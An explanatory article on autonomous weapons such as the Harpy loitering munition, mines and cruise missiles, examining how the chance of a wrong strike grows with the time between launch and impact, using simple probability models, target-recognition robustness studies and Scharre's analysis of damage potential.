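# Autonomous Weapons That Act Long After Launch: The Risk That Circumstances Have Changed

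## What is the time gap between a human launch decision and an autonomous strike?

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The time gap is the time between activation and a strike. Some of these weapons strike within seconds. Others search an area for hours, and a mine can lie in place for years. The person judges that the attack is justified when they activate the weapon. By the time it strikes, the target may have driven off, civilians may have come near it, or the fighting that called for the attack may be over.

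The usual example is the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s and is made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It is a loitering munition, a single-use flying weapon that can search or wait over an area before it strikes. It is designed to destroy air defence radars. Crews can move these radars, so an attacker often knows which district a radar is in but not exactly where.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy, a munition made by IAI, gets from launch to strike. The operator designates a search area, and the munition carries a preset list of the radio frequency bands that enemy radars use. After launch, it flies to the area along a programmed route or by satellite coordinates, and circles there. When it picks up a signal in one of the listed bands, it can home in on the source and dive into it without anyone confirming the target.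 If the radar goes silent first, the munition breaks off and resumes circling. The launch decision therefore covers any radar that transmits in those bands within the search area until the fuel runs out, and IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours. The target and the time of the strike depend on which radar crew switches on its set, and when. The Harpy has no camera, so it can't detect what else is near the antenna.

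That is how the weapon is designed to work. IAI developed a radio link for it in the early 2000s, and Bode and Watts could not verify whether or when any military has used it in its autonomous mode.

The definition above is close to the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026. Two of its terms recur throughout the debate. Activation is the point after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. For many munitions, this is the launch. The target profile is the general pattern, such as a radar signal or a vehicle's shape, that triggers a strike when the sensors detect it. For the Harpy, the profile is the list of frequency bands. A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, and the ICRC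 counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

Not everyone counts mines as autonomous weapons. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) notes that states have not agreed on a common definition, and that most discussions leave mines out because they are simple and predictable and stay where they are put. The paper treats fully autonomous weapons as a rare exception in 2015, while the ICRC considers them old and common. Whether the time gap is a new problem therefore depends on which weapons are counted as autonomous.

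Weapons also differ in how much a person can intervene. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person approves each target. With a supervised one, a person watches and can stop the weapon. With a fully autonomous one, no person can intervene during the operation. Scharre and Horowitz stress that these categories describe the relation between person and machine, not how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine with a mechanical switch is fully autonomous, even though it is much simpler than some semi-autonomous missiles.

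### Three delays

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft detects a radar at 06:00, a commander orders a launch at 09:00, and a loitering munition strikes at 13:00. The time gap is the four hours between the launch order and the strike. But the information was already three hours old when the commander gave the order, so it is seven hours old when the munition strikes.

The delay between information and decision affects every weapon, and a commander can shorten it by looking again before giving the order. Once a munition without a radio link is in the air, nobody can use newer information to change or cancel the strike. The delay between launch and strike therefore needs a different remedy. Software that analyzes intelligence faster could move the launch from 09:00 to 06:10, but the munition would still spend four hours over the search area.

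"Delay" can also mean the time between the start of a failure and its correction. This matters mainly for weapons that can strike repeatedly, such as the automatic guns and missile batteries that defend ships and bases. Scharre and Horowitz note that the crew of such a system may be too late to prevent a first wrong shot but can shut the system down before it fires many more. For these weapons, the gap between the human decision and the strike may be a few seconds, while a failure may continue for minutes. With a Harpy, the gap can last for hours, but a wrong strike is over as soon as the warhead explodes.

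### How long different weapons can act after activation

Long gaps between launch and impact are not new. Scharre and Horowitz note that armies have used weapons without a live view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a modern cruise missile can fly for several hours. The people who launch one rely on the nature of the target and a general estimate of who is likely to be near it, but they have picked the target themselves.

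According to Scharre and Horowitz, a loitering munition differs technically from a homing missile chiefly in how long it can fly and how large an area it can cover; its sensor may be no better. A homing missile has a narrow field of view and little fuel, so a crew in effect has to choose a target before firing, or it will probably waste the missile. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy, a loitering munition, can stay up for hours. The longer endurance makes it worthwhile to launch without a known target, and it also creates the time gap between the launch decision and the strike.

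| Weapon | How long it can act after activation | What the person knows at launch | Can anyone call it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Typically minutes | The particular target or group of targets | Some models have a radio link; "fire and forget" models do not |
| Loitering munition | 15 minutes to six hours for anti-personnel models; nine hours advertised for the Harpy | The type of target and the search area | Makers advertise an abort function for most models; it needs a working link |
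| Long-range drone out of radio contact | The rest of its flight, which can exceed 12 hours | The coordinates, or the target or limits that the operator set | Not while the link is down |
| Sea mine or landmine | Until something sets it off, someone clears it or it stops working; this can take years | The place or the mined area, but not who or what will come | No; someone has to go back and clear it |

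In a short article of June 2023, Bode and Watts give flight times of 15 minutes to six hours for anti-personnel models, but in the full study the same range covers anti-personnel and anti-armour models together, with flight distances of 5 to 50 kilometres. Individual models vary widely within that range. The Turkish Kargu-2, a small rotary-wing munition, flies for 30 minutes and up to 10 kilometres.

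Endurance is also only an upper limit on the time gap. IAI's later Harop carries a camera and a two-way radio link. Its operator can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video, orders the attack, and can abort the dive and try again. In that mode, activation in the sense defined above happens when the operator orders the attack, shortly before impact, even if the munition has been in the air for hours. According to Aviram (2025), in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, seekers that home on radar emissions work entirely without a person, while camera-guided ones need an operator until they have locked on to a target. He expects cheap and reliable target recognition software to remove that need, which would make the radio link optional too. The same airframe could then have a gap of seconds or hours, depending on a setting.

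Distance alone can cut the link between operator and weapon. Aviram puts the limit of communication with a ground station at about 200 kilometres, while the Iranian Shahed-136 can fly 2,500. At the cruising speed he lists, 185 kilometres per hour, the full distance takes more than 13 hours. The gap can be this long even though the Shahed does not choose its own target. It flies to coordinates that someone entered, and analysts cited by Bode and Watts consider it incapable of hitting a moving target, though it may be able to receive new coordinates on the way. The person who launches it knows what stood there at launch, but not who will be in the building half a day later.

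Mines have by far the longest gaps and the least freedom of movement. The person who lays a mine knows where it is, but Scharre and Horowitz say that keeping control of it also requires accurate records and continued possession of the ground. Forces that scatter mines from aircraft or artillery know only the area where they landed. The encapsulated torpedo mine is an exception because it waits in place until a ship passes and then releases a torpedo that pursues the ship. Russia and China had one such mine, the PMK-2, in service in 2015. Scharre and Horowitz consider this type closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. The ICRC cites mines as a warning because armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and the harm to civilians eventually led states to adopt special treaties.

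### Choosing a target and following one

Much of what manufacturers call autonomy has little to do with choosing targets. A munition may steer itself along a route, circle, or keep its camera on a truck that an operator has marked. Under the ICRC's definition, autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen, does not make a weapon an autonomous weapon system. Scharre and Horowitz classify such weapons as semi-autonomous for the same reason.

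The distinction affects how changed circumstances can lead to a wrong strike. If an operator marks a truck and the drone follows it for the last 20 seconds, the operator saw the truck and its surroundings moments before the strike, though civilians may still run into the blast area. If the drone searches for anything that looks like a truck, nobody has seen the target it finds.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) divides what the industry calls "last mile" autonomy into two kinds. In one, the weapon makes the final choice of target within narrow limits that people set beforehand. In the other, software takes over to finish the mission only if the drone loses contact with its operator, as can happen under jamming. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones, for example, offers a module that it says guides a drone to the target even after communication fails or while the target is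 moving.

If such a drone continues towards the vehicle its operator marked, it is following a target. But if it loses sight of that vehicle behind a row of trees and then picks up a similar one, it has in effect selected a new target, even if the manufacturer describes the feature differently. The moment of activation is also harder to identify, because the operator expected to stay in control throughout but enabled a mode before take-off that needs no operator. Wood and colleagues think the problems of these systems are mostly about reliability, predictability and the likelihood of targeting mistakes. That seems right for a flight of a few seconds, but the longer the drone can fly alone, the more its reliability depends on conditions the operator never saw.

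### What Bode and Watts found about human control

Bode and Watts produced the most detailed public study of loitering munitions. They catalogued 24 models from ten countries and recorded what was publicly known about each model's navigation and targeting and the role of its operator. At least 16 states had acquired these munitions. The study also includes case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

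Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 models as requiring an operator to approve the target, and most have the abort function, which lets the operator break off the attack if, for example, a civilian walks into view. All 24 appear to have some automatic navigation. At least eight have target or object recognition software, according to advertisements or descriptions that Bode and Watts could not verify. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. They conclude that the models they examined appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets on their own, even where the manufacturer says a person must approve.

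Bode and Watts also found that the uses of loitering munitions had broadened. The first ones targeted radars, but of the 24 in the catalogue, 14 can attack people and 18 are offered for use in populated areas. They argue that weapons which select targets by sensor, over growing distances and times, make it harder to predict where, when and against whom force will be used, and that this may leave human control "more nominal than meaningful". They also worry that operators who must approve each strike may, under the stress of combat, uncritically trust what the software proposes. The evidence for this second concern is indirect, since it comes from general research on how people over-trust automated systems rather than from observation of loitering munition crews.

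The Libyan case shows how little outsiders can establish. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used the Kargu-2 and other munitions against retreating troops a year earlier, and that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". The passage, one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, does not state outright which mode the Kargu-2 was in or whether its strikes killed anyone, though news media presented it as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer, STM, had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN report, it described the strike as entirely the operator's work and claimed autonomy only for navigation. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its description of the weapon rather than the weapon itself.

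Bode and Watts acknowledge that their sources can mislead in both directions, since companies have reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and to play it down before the United Nations. Neither kind of statement shows the rules under which soldiers operate the weapon. Bode and Watts also advocate a treaty, and published the study with Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Their catalogue is good evidence of what the makers were offering in early 2023, but much weaker evidence of how long any munition had been acting alone when it struck. In their article that June, they wrote that loitering munitions did not appear to be in use as autonomous weapons at the time.

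### Use in 2025 and 2026

According to the ICRC, militaries currently use most autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. In most cases no civilians are present, or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the large exception to this pattern. The ICRC is concerned about a trend towards more kinds of targets, more settings, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions that search for targets.

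Autonomous target selection is not new, as Wood and colleagues point out. They list anti-radar weapons, anti-tank weapons and an American long-range anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel in a group. But their Ukrainian examples of last-mile autonomy rest largely on manufacturers' claims about their own products.

Reporting from Ukraine in 2026 suggests that drones' use of artificial intelligence is growing rapidly, mostly in the final approach. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") describes the increasing battlefield use of such drones and explains how their terminal guidance works, why jamming may become less effective against it, and what dummy targets can achieve. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and a constant link") reports that the software helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets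 and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

Other accounts go further and describe or predict operations without a human operator. The headline of Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, means "Found it, hit it, already without an operator". But a remark quoted beneath it describes software that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a small square around it, which sounds more like help for a pilot than a replacement. In 2022, Ukrainian Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar had already spoken of fully robotic operations without human intervention. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) offers an opinion about the future, fearing that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting.

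There is strong public evidence of drones that follow a target on their own in the last stretch of flight, but little of drones that search for hours and then choose a target themselves. This is partly because an explosion looks the same whether an operator confirmed the target ten seconds earlier or set a search area three hours earlier, and the forces that launched the weapon hold the records that would show the difference.

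## Why does the chance of a wrong strike grow as time passes?

A wrong strike is one that the person who activated the weapon would have called off if they had known the conditions at the moment of impact. Most wrong strikes are what the US Department of Defense calls unintended engagements, which are uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) adds a case that fits this definition poorly. In a crisis that has not yet become a war, a weapon might hit a legitimate enemy target when its operator wanted no attack.

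The chance of a wrong strike can grow with time even if the weapon works as its makers intended. The situation on the ground can change, and a weapon that searches for targets passes over more objects the longer it flies. Weapons that use machine learning to recognise targets carry a further risk because the conditions they meet may differ from those in their training data.

### What can change after launch

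| What changes | Example | Why the weapon may strike anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The target's position | A missile launcher drives off and a bus parks in its place | A weapon flying to fixed coordinates hits the place; a searching one may find something similar nearby |
| The target's use | Soldiers abandon a truck and a family flees in it | The truck looks the same to the sensor |
| Who is nearby | Refugees stop beside a radar, or friendly troops advance past it | The target profile describes the target, not its surroundings |
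| Weather and light | Fog, snow or dusk | The sensor picks up less of the detail that separates a tank from a tractor |
| The enemy's deceptions | A crew sets up a decoy | The decoy matches the target profile |
| The purpose of the attack | A ceasefire begins | Tanks and radars look the same before and after |

These changes lead to a wrong strike only if something triggers the weapon and nothing stops it in time. Suppose that refugees stop beside a radar while a Harpy munition is circling overhead. The Harpy will dive only if the crew switches the radar on, but it will then do so whether or not the refugees are there.

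Some changes make a wrong strike less likely. Civilians who were near the target at launch may leave. If the target leaves and nothing else in the area matches the profile, a searching munition will run out of fuel without striking anything.

### A simple model of change

The following model is only an illustration. Call a change relevant if it would have led the person to call off the attack, and suppose that relevant changes happen at a constant average rate r, with no change making another more or less likely. Divide the time t since launch into n short steps. The chance that a given step passes without a relevant change is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance that all n steps do is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt). The chance of at least one relevant change by time t is therefore

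1 − e^(−rt).

Assume, for illustration, that r is 0.1 per hour, or one relevant change every ten hours on average; this rate has not been measured. The HARM anti-radar missile flies for four and a half minutes, for which the formula gives a chance of 0.75%. Scharre puts the Harpy's endurance at more than two and a half hours, a figure from a 2013 survey. The formula gives 22% for two and a half hours and 59% for the nine hours that the maker advertises.

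| Assumed rate of relevant changes | After 4.5 minutes | After 2.5 hours | After 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per hour (quiet area) | 0.07% | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.1 per hour | 0.75% | 22% | 59% |
| 1 per hour (busy area) | 7.2% | 92% | over 99.9% |

While the chance of a relevant change is small, it grows almost in proportion to time. It then levels off, because it cannot exceed 100%. The rate of change matters as much as the time, so nine hours over the quiet area carry about the same chance as four and a half minutes over the busy one.

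These are the chances of a relevant change, and the chance of a wrong strike is lower. If one relevant change in four triggers an attack, and something stops half of those attacks, wrong strikes happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0125 per hour. Over two and a half hours, the chance of a wrong strike is then about 3%, compared with a 22% chance of a relevant change.

### Where the model fails

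The formula gives the chance that something relevant has happened at some point since launch, but many changes are temporary, such as a bus stopping near the target and then driving on. If buses arrive at a rate of 0.1 per hour and stay for half an hour on average, the chance that one is there at the moment of the strike rises to just under 5% within about two hours and then levels off. For temporary changes like this, the risk differs greatly between a flight of five minutes and one of two hours, but hardly at all between two hours and nine. Permanent changes, such as a ceasefire or a family moving into an empty house, follow the original formula.

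The rate is not constant when civilians follow daily patterns. A street market fills up at eight in the morning and is empty at night, so a munition launched at five in the afternoon may be less dangerous to civilians at midnight than at launch. The formula can account for a known pattern by replacing rt with the sum of the varying rate over the flight, but war disrupts the routines of people who live near it, which makes the pattern harder to know.

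Changes also come in clusters. Shelling can drive a whole town onto the roads within an hour, and a ceasefire changes the situation for every weapon in the air at once. For the same average number of changes, clustering makes any single flight less likely to encounter one, because the changes fall into fewer periods. But when a cluster occurs, many weapons can make wrong strikes around the same time.

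An enemy who reacts to the weapon is even harder to model with a formula. Once radar crews know that a munition is circling, they can switch off their radars, which keeps it searching for longer, or set up transmitters that imitate a radar. Scharre describes "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a system's predictable responses to trick it into certain actions. The launch itself would then affect the rate of relevant changes, so records of how often trucks or civilians moved through the area before the attack would be a poor guide to that rate.

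In some places, though, very little changes. Scharre thinks militaries could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully where no civilians are present, such as undersea, if they restrict the weapons enough in time and space. In an empty stretch of ocean, r may be close to zero, so several more hours would add little risk. This is the best argument for treating the time gap as manageable, and it means that the number of hours that is safe depends on where the weapon is used.

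### More time also means more ground searched

Even if nothing on the ground changes, a searching weapon runs a growing risk of striking the wrong object because it passes over more of them. The expected number of encounters with look-alikes, meaning objects that the sensor could mistake for the target, is

density × search width × speed × time.

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) bases its analysis for the US Air Force on the density of look-alikes multiplied by the area searched. If a munition flies at 100 kilometres per hour and scans a strip 500 metres wide, it covers 50 square kilometres an hour. With one look-alike per 10 square kilometres, it will have passed 5 on average after one hour and 12.5 after two and a half hours.

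If the software mistakes 5% of these for targets, the munition makes an average of 0.005 false attacks per square kilometre. The simulations in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) include this rate. At that rate, the chance of a false attack is 1.9% in the first four and a half minutes, 22% in the first hour and 46% in the first two and a half hours. This assumes the munition does not find a real target first, which would end its search.

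Kish and colleagues accounted for this competition between real and false targets. In one of their examples, a munition looks for a single stationary target in an area with about 25 look-alikes. When the sensor is tuned to give the best chance of hitting the real target, it mistakes only about 2.5% of look-alikes for targets. The munition still attacks a wrong object 32% of the time and the right one 54% of the time. A stricter setting, which caps false attacks at 20%, lowers the chance of hitting the real target to 48%. By the same formula, searching half the area with the first setting would reduce false attacks to about 18%, if the real target is in that half.

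Their most worrying result concerns sensors whose strictness can vary during the flight. If the only aim is to hit the real target, the best setting becomes steadily less strict until, shortly before the end of the search, the munition should attack anything it detects. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. The munition is about to crash anyway, so attacking a doubtful target sacrifices no later chance of a hit. The tighter the cap on false attacks, the closer the best setting comes to a constant one, and in their example varying the strictness improved the chance of a hit by at most 3.4%. They did not describe any weapon in service, but a designer who followed the solution without a cap would make the munition least selective when the information behind the launch was oldest.

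The number of look-alikes depends heavily on location. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than from one looking for a command van near a highway junction. He also warns against treating the errors of several munitions as independent. In his example, a munition has a 10% chance of attacking an object that is not a target. If another munition has already attacked the same object by mistake, the chance rises to 14.5%, because the object is probably a kind that the software tends to misidentify.

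The product of density, width, speed and time applies only while the munition is searching new ground. A munition that circles over the same few fields for two hours passes over the same parked tractors repeatedly, and software that rejects a tractor on the first pass will probably reject it on later passes unless the light or the angle changes. Most of the later risk comes from vehicles that arrive after the first pass.

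Scharre points out that a HARM could hit a wrong object only if the object were within the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active. He argues that even if both weapons used the same sensor and software, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target because it searches for longer and over a wider area.

### A ship that moves while a missile is in flight

Many missiles look for their target again when they arrive, so they can still hit one that has moved during the flight. In an example from NDIA, an American defence industry association, impact comes 280 seconds after the information about the target, including 240 seconds of flight. For a stationary target, the total error is 14 metres. If the target moves at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace, and nobody corrects for it, the error is 336 metres. A laser seeker's field of view would still cover enough ground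 to find a laser spot that someone keeps on the target. A missile with an infrared or radar seeker has to distinguish the target from whatever else is in view.

At sea, the distances are much larger. Suppose a missile takes half an hour to fly 400 kilometres. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots, about 56 kilometres per hour, could travel up to 28 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 2,400 square kilometres. If there is one other ship per 500 square kilometres, the circle contains about five others. The area grows with the square of time, so after an hour the circle would cover 9,700 square kilometres and contain about 19 other ships.

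According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, began to fly in a serpentine pattern some distance before the target's expected position, listened for radar emissions, and used its own radar to lock on to a target it had detected. This search helped the missile find a ship that had moved, but it also brought other ships into view. The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985) asked whether anyone would know if friendly or neutral shipping was close to the target. *Air-launched missile attacks on ships* (Nyland, 1979) had modelled attacks in which the identity of each ship was uncertain, and found that confusion limited the missiles more than the ships' ability to ward off sea-skimming attacks did.

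An analysis from the maritime security centre CIMSEC (2024) raises a good objection to the ship example. It argues that a warship is practically standing still compared with a missile, and that most of the uncertainty builds up before launch, while commanders assess reports and get enough missiles ready. This is right for fast missiles. If a missile travels 100 kilometres at a kilometre per second, a 30-knot ship can move only 1.5 kilometres during the flight. The objection is less convincing for slow missiles. If the last sighting is two hours old at launch and the flight takes half an hour, the flight accounts for over a third of the final search area, because that half hour adds as much area as the first 90 minutes after the sighting.

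### When conditions differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a machine-learning system's training data and those in which it is used. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on clean, sunny images, which may perform poorly in the rain. Such a shift can occur during a weapon's flight when the weather turns or the target drives from open country into a town.

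*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift, and they affect a weapon in different ways. Let x be the sensor data and y the correct label, such as "military truck".

- In a covariate shift, the distribution of x changes. Fog makes every truck look greyer, but a military truck is still a military truck.
- In a label shift, the mix of y changes while each kind of object looks the same as before. Military trucks leave the area and civilian ones arrive.
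- In a concept shift, x stays the same and the correct label for it changes. The army truck now has a family in it.
- In a contextual shift, the wider setting changes. The example in the source is a self-driving car that has to take a tunnel because its bridge is closed. For a weapon, a ceasefire is similar.

A label shift can make a weapon dangerous without loss of accuracy. Suppose software accepts 90% of military trucks and 5% of civilian ones as targets. With ten of each in the area, it accepts an average of 9 military trucks and 0.5 civilian ones, so about 5% of the trucks it accepts are civilian. Three hours later, the area contains one military truck and 40 civilian ones. The same software now accepts an average of 0.9 military trucks and 2 civilian ones, so about 69% of the trucks it accepts are civilian.

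Recent tests have mostly examined changes in appearance. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested software that identifies 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can map the ground at night and through cloud. He trained a network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory area, a city and woodland. The network named the correct type in 96.8% of held-out images from the training scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from the new scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

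Shaya then blanked out parts of the images to find the cause. With the vehicle removed, a network could identify its type from the background alone in 75.6% of images from the training scenes, but in only 6.9% from the new ones. The networks had partly learned which ground each type of vehicle stood on. A network given only the vehicle did better in the new scenes, at 30.8%, so the background had been misleading. But 30.8% is very low, so the misleading background explains only a small part of the loss. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did worse than the ordinary network, at 16.8%.

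The angle from which the radar looks down matters too. With the amount of training data held fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. In another experiment, the training data included images from the test angle for most vehicle types, but not for ten of them. When the nearest training angle for those ten types was 45 degrees away, the network identified 9% of their images correctly and labelled 89.5% as types it had seen from the test angle, rather than as unknown.

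In a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on real photographs of seven of these types, 190 without camouflage and 303 with foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both finding the vehicle and naming it correctly. The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. When they used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training images, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering slightly less than half of the loss. Drawing black bars across the training images instead raised it to 62.6.

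The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. That could matter a great deal in a war where one side drives Leopard 2 tanks and the other T-90s, both of which were in the test. However, there were few test images, Stein and colleagues tried only one detector, and the view from a diving munition is very different.

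Camouflage can also be designed to fool detection software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested such patterns on vehicles placed in five new backgrounds for each type of scene, with changes of weather and season, and the patterns still fooled the detectors. The test used edited images, but if the result holds in the field, a crew would not have to repaint its vehicle each time it moved. When a detector misses a camouflaged tank, the munition stays in the air and encounters other objects, which it could then strike by mistake.

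The system that scores best in one setting may not be the best in another. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for software that spots landmines from drones and ground robots, the detectors ranked differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

All these tests compare one set of conditions with another, so they measure how much a change can reduce accuracy. They do not follow a weapon through a flight or measure how often such changes happen in three hours. Shaya's figures are also not rates of wrong strikes. His network had to identify which of 40 types a vehicle was, and confusing two kinds of van would not affect whether a weapon looking for tanks attacked.

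### Faults that were there at launch

A wrong strike three hours after launch may have a cause other than a change during those three hours. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or what it will do and what effects it will have in particular circumstances. An anti-personnel mine may reliably go off every time a certain weight presses on it, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC adds that a system that behaves predictably in one environment may stop doing so if that environment changes.

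Shaya's network was wrong about 3% of the time in the scenes it had trained on and 77% of the time in the new scenes. The 3% error rate exists even when nothing has changed, and a longer search produces more of these errors because the system examines more vehicles. The rest of the 77% comes from the change of scene.

In practice, errors caused by changed circumstances can be difficult to separate from those caused by faults present at launch. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. The new conditions exposed a fault that had been in the software since before take-off. More thorough testing on the ground could have found it, but no test of a munition can establish whether refugees will be standing beside the target radar when the munition arrives.

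## Why can an error do more harm when no one can step in?

Two weapons can be equally likely to strike a wrong target and still differ greatly in risk. A person who learns of the first wrong strike in time can prevent a second, but if nobody can step in, the weapon can keep striking wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, fuel or targets. Scharre therefore splits risk into the probability of a failure and its consequences. He counts any loss of effective control as a failure, whether the cause is a software fault, an enemy's trick or a change in the surroundings.

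He measures the consequences by damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it or it stops. It depends on five factors:

- the hazard of the task, which includes the size of the warhead and the kind of target (a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks radars)
- the time between the failure and its correction
- the speed at which the weapon can attack one target after another
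- the ammunition it carries
- the area it can reach.

Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one shows how the factors interact. Let h be the harm from one wrong strike, v the number of wrong attacks per hour, T the hours until correction, m the number of shots on board, and n the number of wrong objects within reach that the weapon would attack. Then

harm before correction ≈ h × the smallest of (v × T, m, n).

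Suppose a drone carries four missiles and makes a wrong attack every half hour, with ten suitable objects in its area. If its operator stops it after an hour, it has hit two of them. After two hours it has hit four and has no missiles left, so further delay adds no harm. A gun that fires at a new target every five seconds could make 12 wrong attacks in the minute its crew needs to react, if it has enough ammunition and targets. A single-use munition can make at most one wrong strike, however long it flies.

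### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre applies this to four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to attack enemy radars. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy, exist, and the other two are hypothetical drones. Suppose the software mistakes a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Wrong targets one weapon can hit | What operators can do after the first error |
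|---|---|---|---|
| HARM (homing missile) | The person who fires it | One, if it is in view during a flight of minutes | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy (loitering munition) | The munition, within a search area | One, anywhere in the area over several hours | Launch no more, though they may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | The drone proposes, a person approves | One for each mistaken approval | Refuse the next request |
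| Drone that does not ask | The drone, within a search area | As many as it has missiles | Nothing until it returns, if there is no link |

The Harpy searches for longer and over a wider area than the HARM, but each can strike only once. Scharre concludes that the Harpy has the greater damage potential. For a single munition, that is hard to reconcile with his own definition of the term, because neither weapon can hit more than one wrong target. The Harpy's longer search raises the probability that it will hit one.

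His conclusion does hold for a series of launches. The average number of munitions in the air is the launch rate multiplied by the flight time. If a crew launches six Harpies an hour, each with an endurance of two and a half hours, and few find a target early, about 15 will be in the air at once. At the same launch rate, there will usually be one HARM in the air or none. When the crew hears of the first wrong strike, it can stop launching, but the Harpies already in the air have the same fault, and the crew may be unable to stop them.

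The drone that does not ask for approval can strike more times than the Harpy. With six missiles, it could hit six wrong targets on one flight. Scharre expects it to stay up for 8 to 24 hours and perhaps to roam thousands of miles, so it could also operate for longer and over a larger area. Unlike the Harpy, it comes back, so its crew can find out what it did and correct the software before the next mission.

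Two drones can have the same endurance, search area and missiles, and differ only in that one sends a person an image of each target and waits for an answer. The person may approve a wrong target and discover the mistake only after the strike, but can then refuse the next one. So a long flight doesn't by itself give a weapon a high damage potential.

An out-of-control drone can cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with the point that an armed drone that ignores commands would keep its own side's forces out of an area, like an accidental minefield.

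### When identical weapons fail together

Copies of a weapon run the same software and usually share its faults. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type in operation at once could do. People in the same situation, by contrast, often reach different conclusions, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake.

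The average number of errors does not show this difference. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, each with a 1% chance of striking a wrong target. If the errors are independent, the average is one wrong strike, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If all the errors come from one shared fault that affects either every munition or none, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 strike wrong targets.

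Real weapons fall somewhere between these extremes, because a shared fault matters only where something triggers it. Munitions launched together are likely to meet the same trigger, such as fog, a ceasefire or a new kind of decoy. An enemy who learns to fool one munition can also fool the others. Human crews aren't fully independent either, since a false intelligence report or a badly written order can mislead many of them at once. But they have more chances to notice the error, and the first crew to see something odd can warn the rest.

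Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had defences against earthquakes, floods and power cuts. In 2011 an earthquake cut the grid power and caused a tsunami that went over the flood walls. The flood knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators together, so they could not serve as backups for one another.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. According to Perrow, such accidents may be rare, but over a long enough period they are inevitable.

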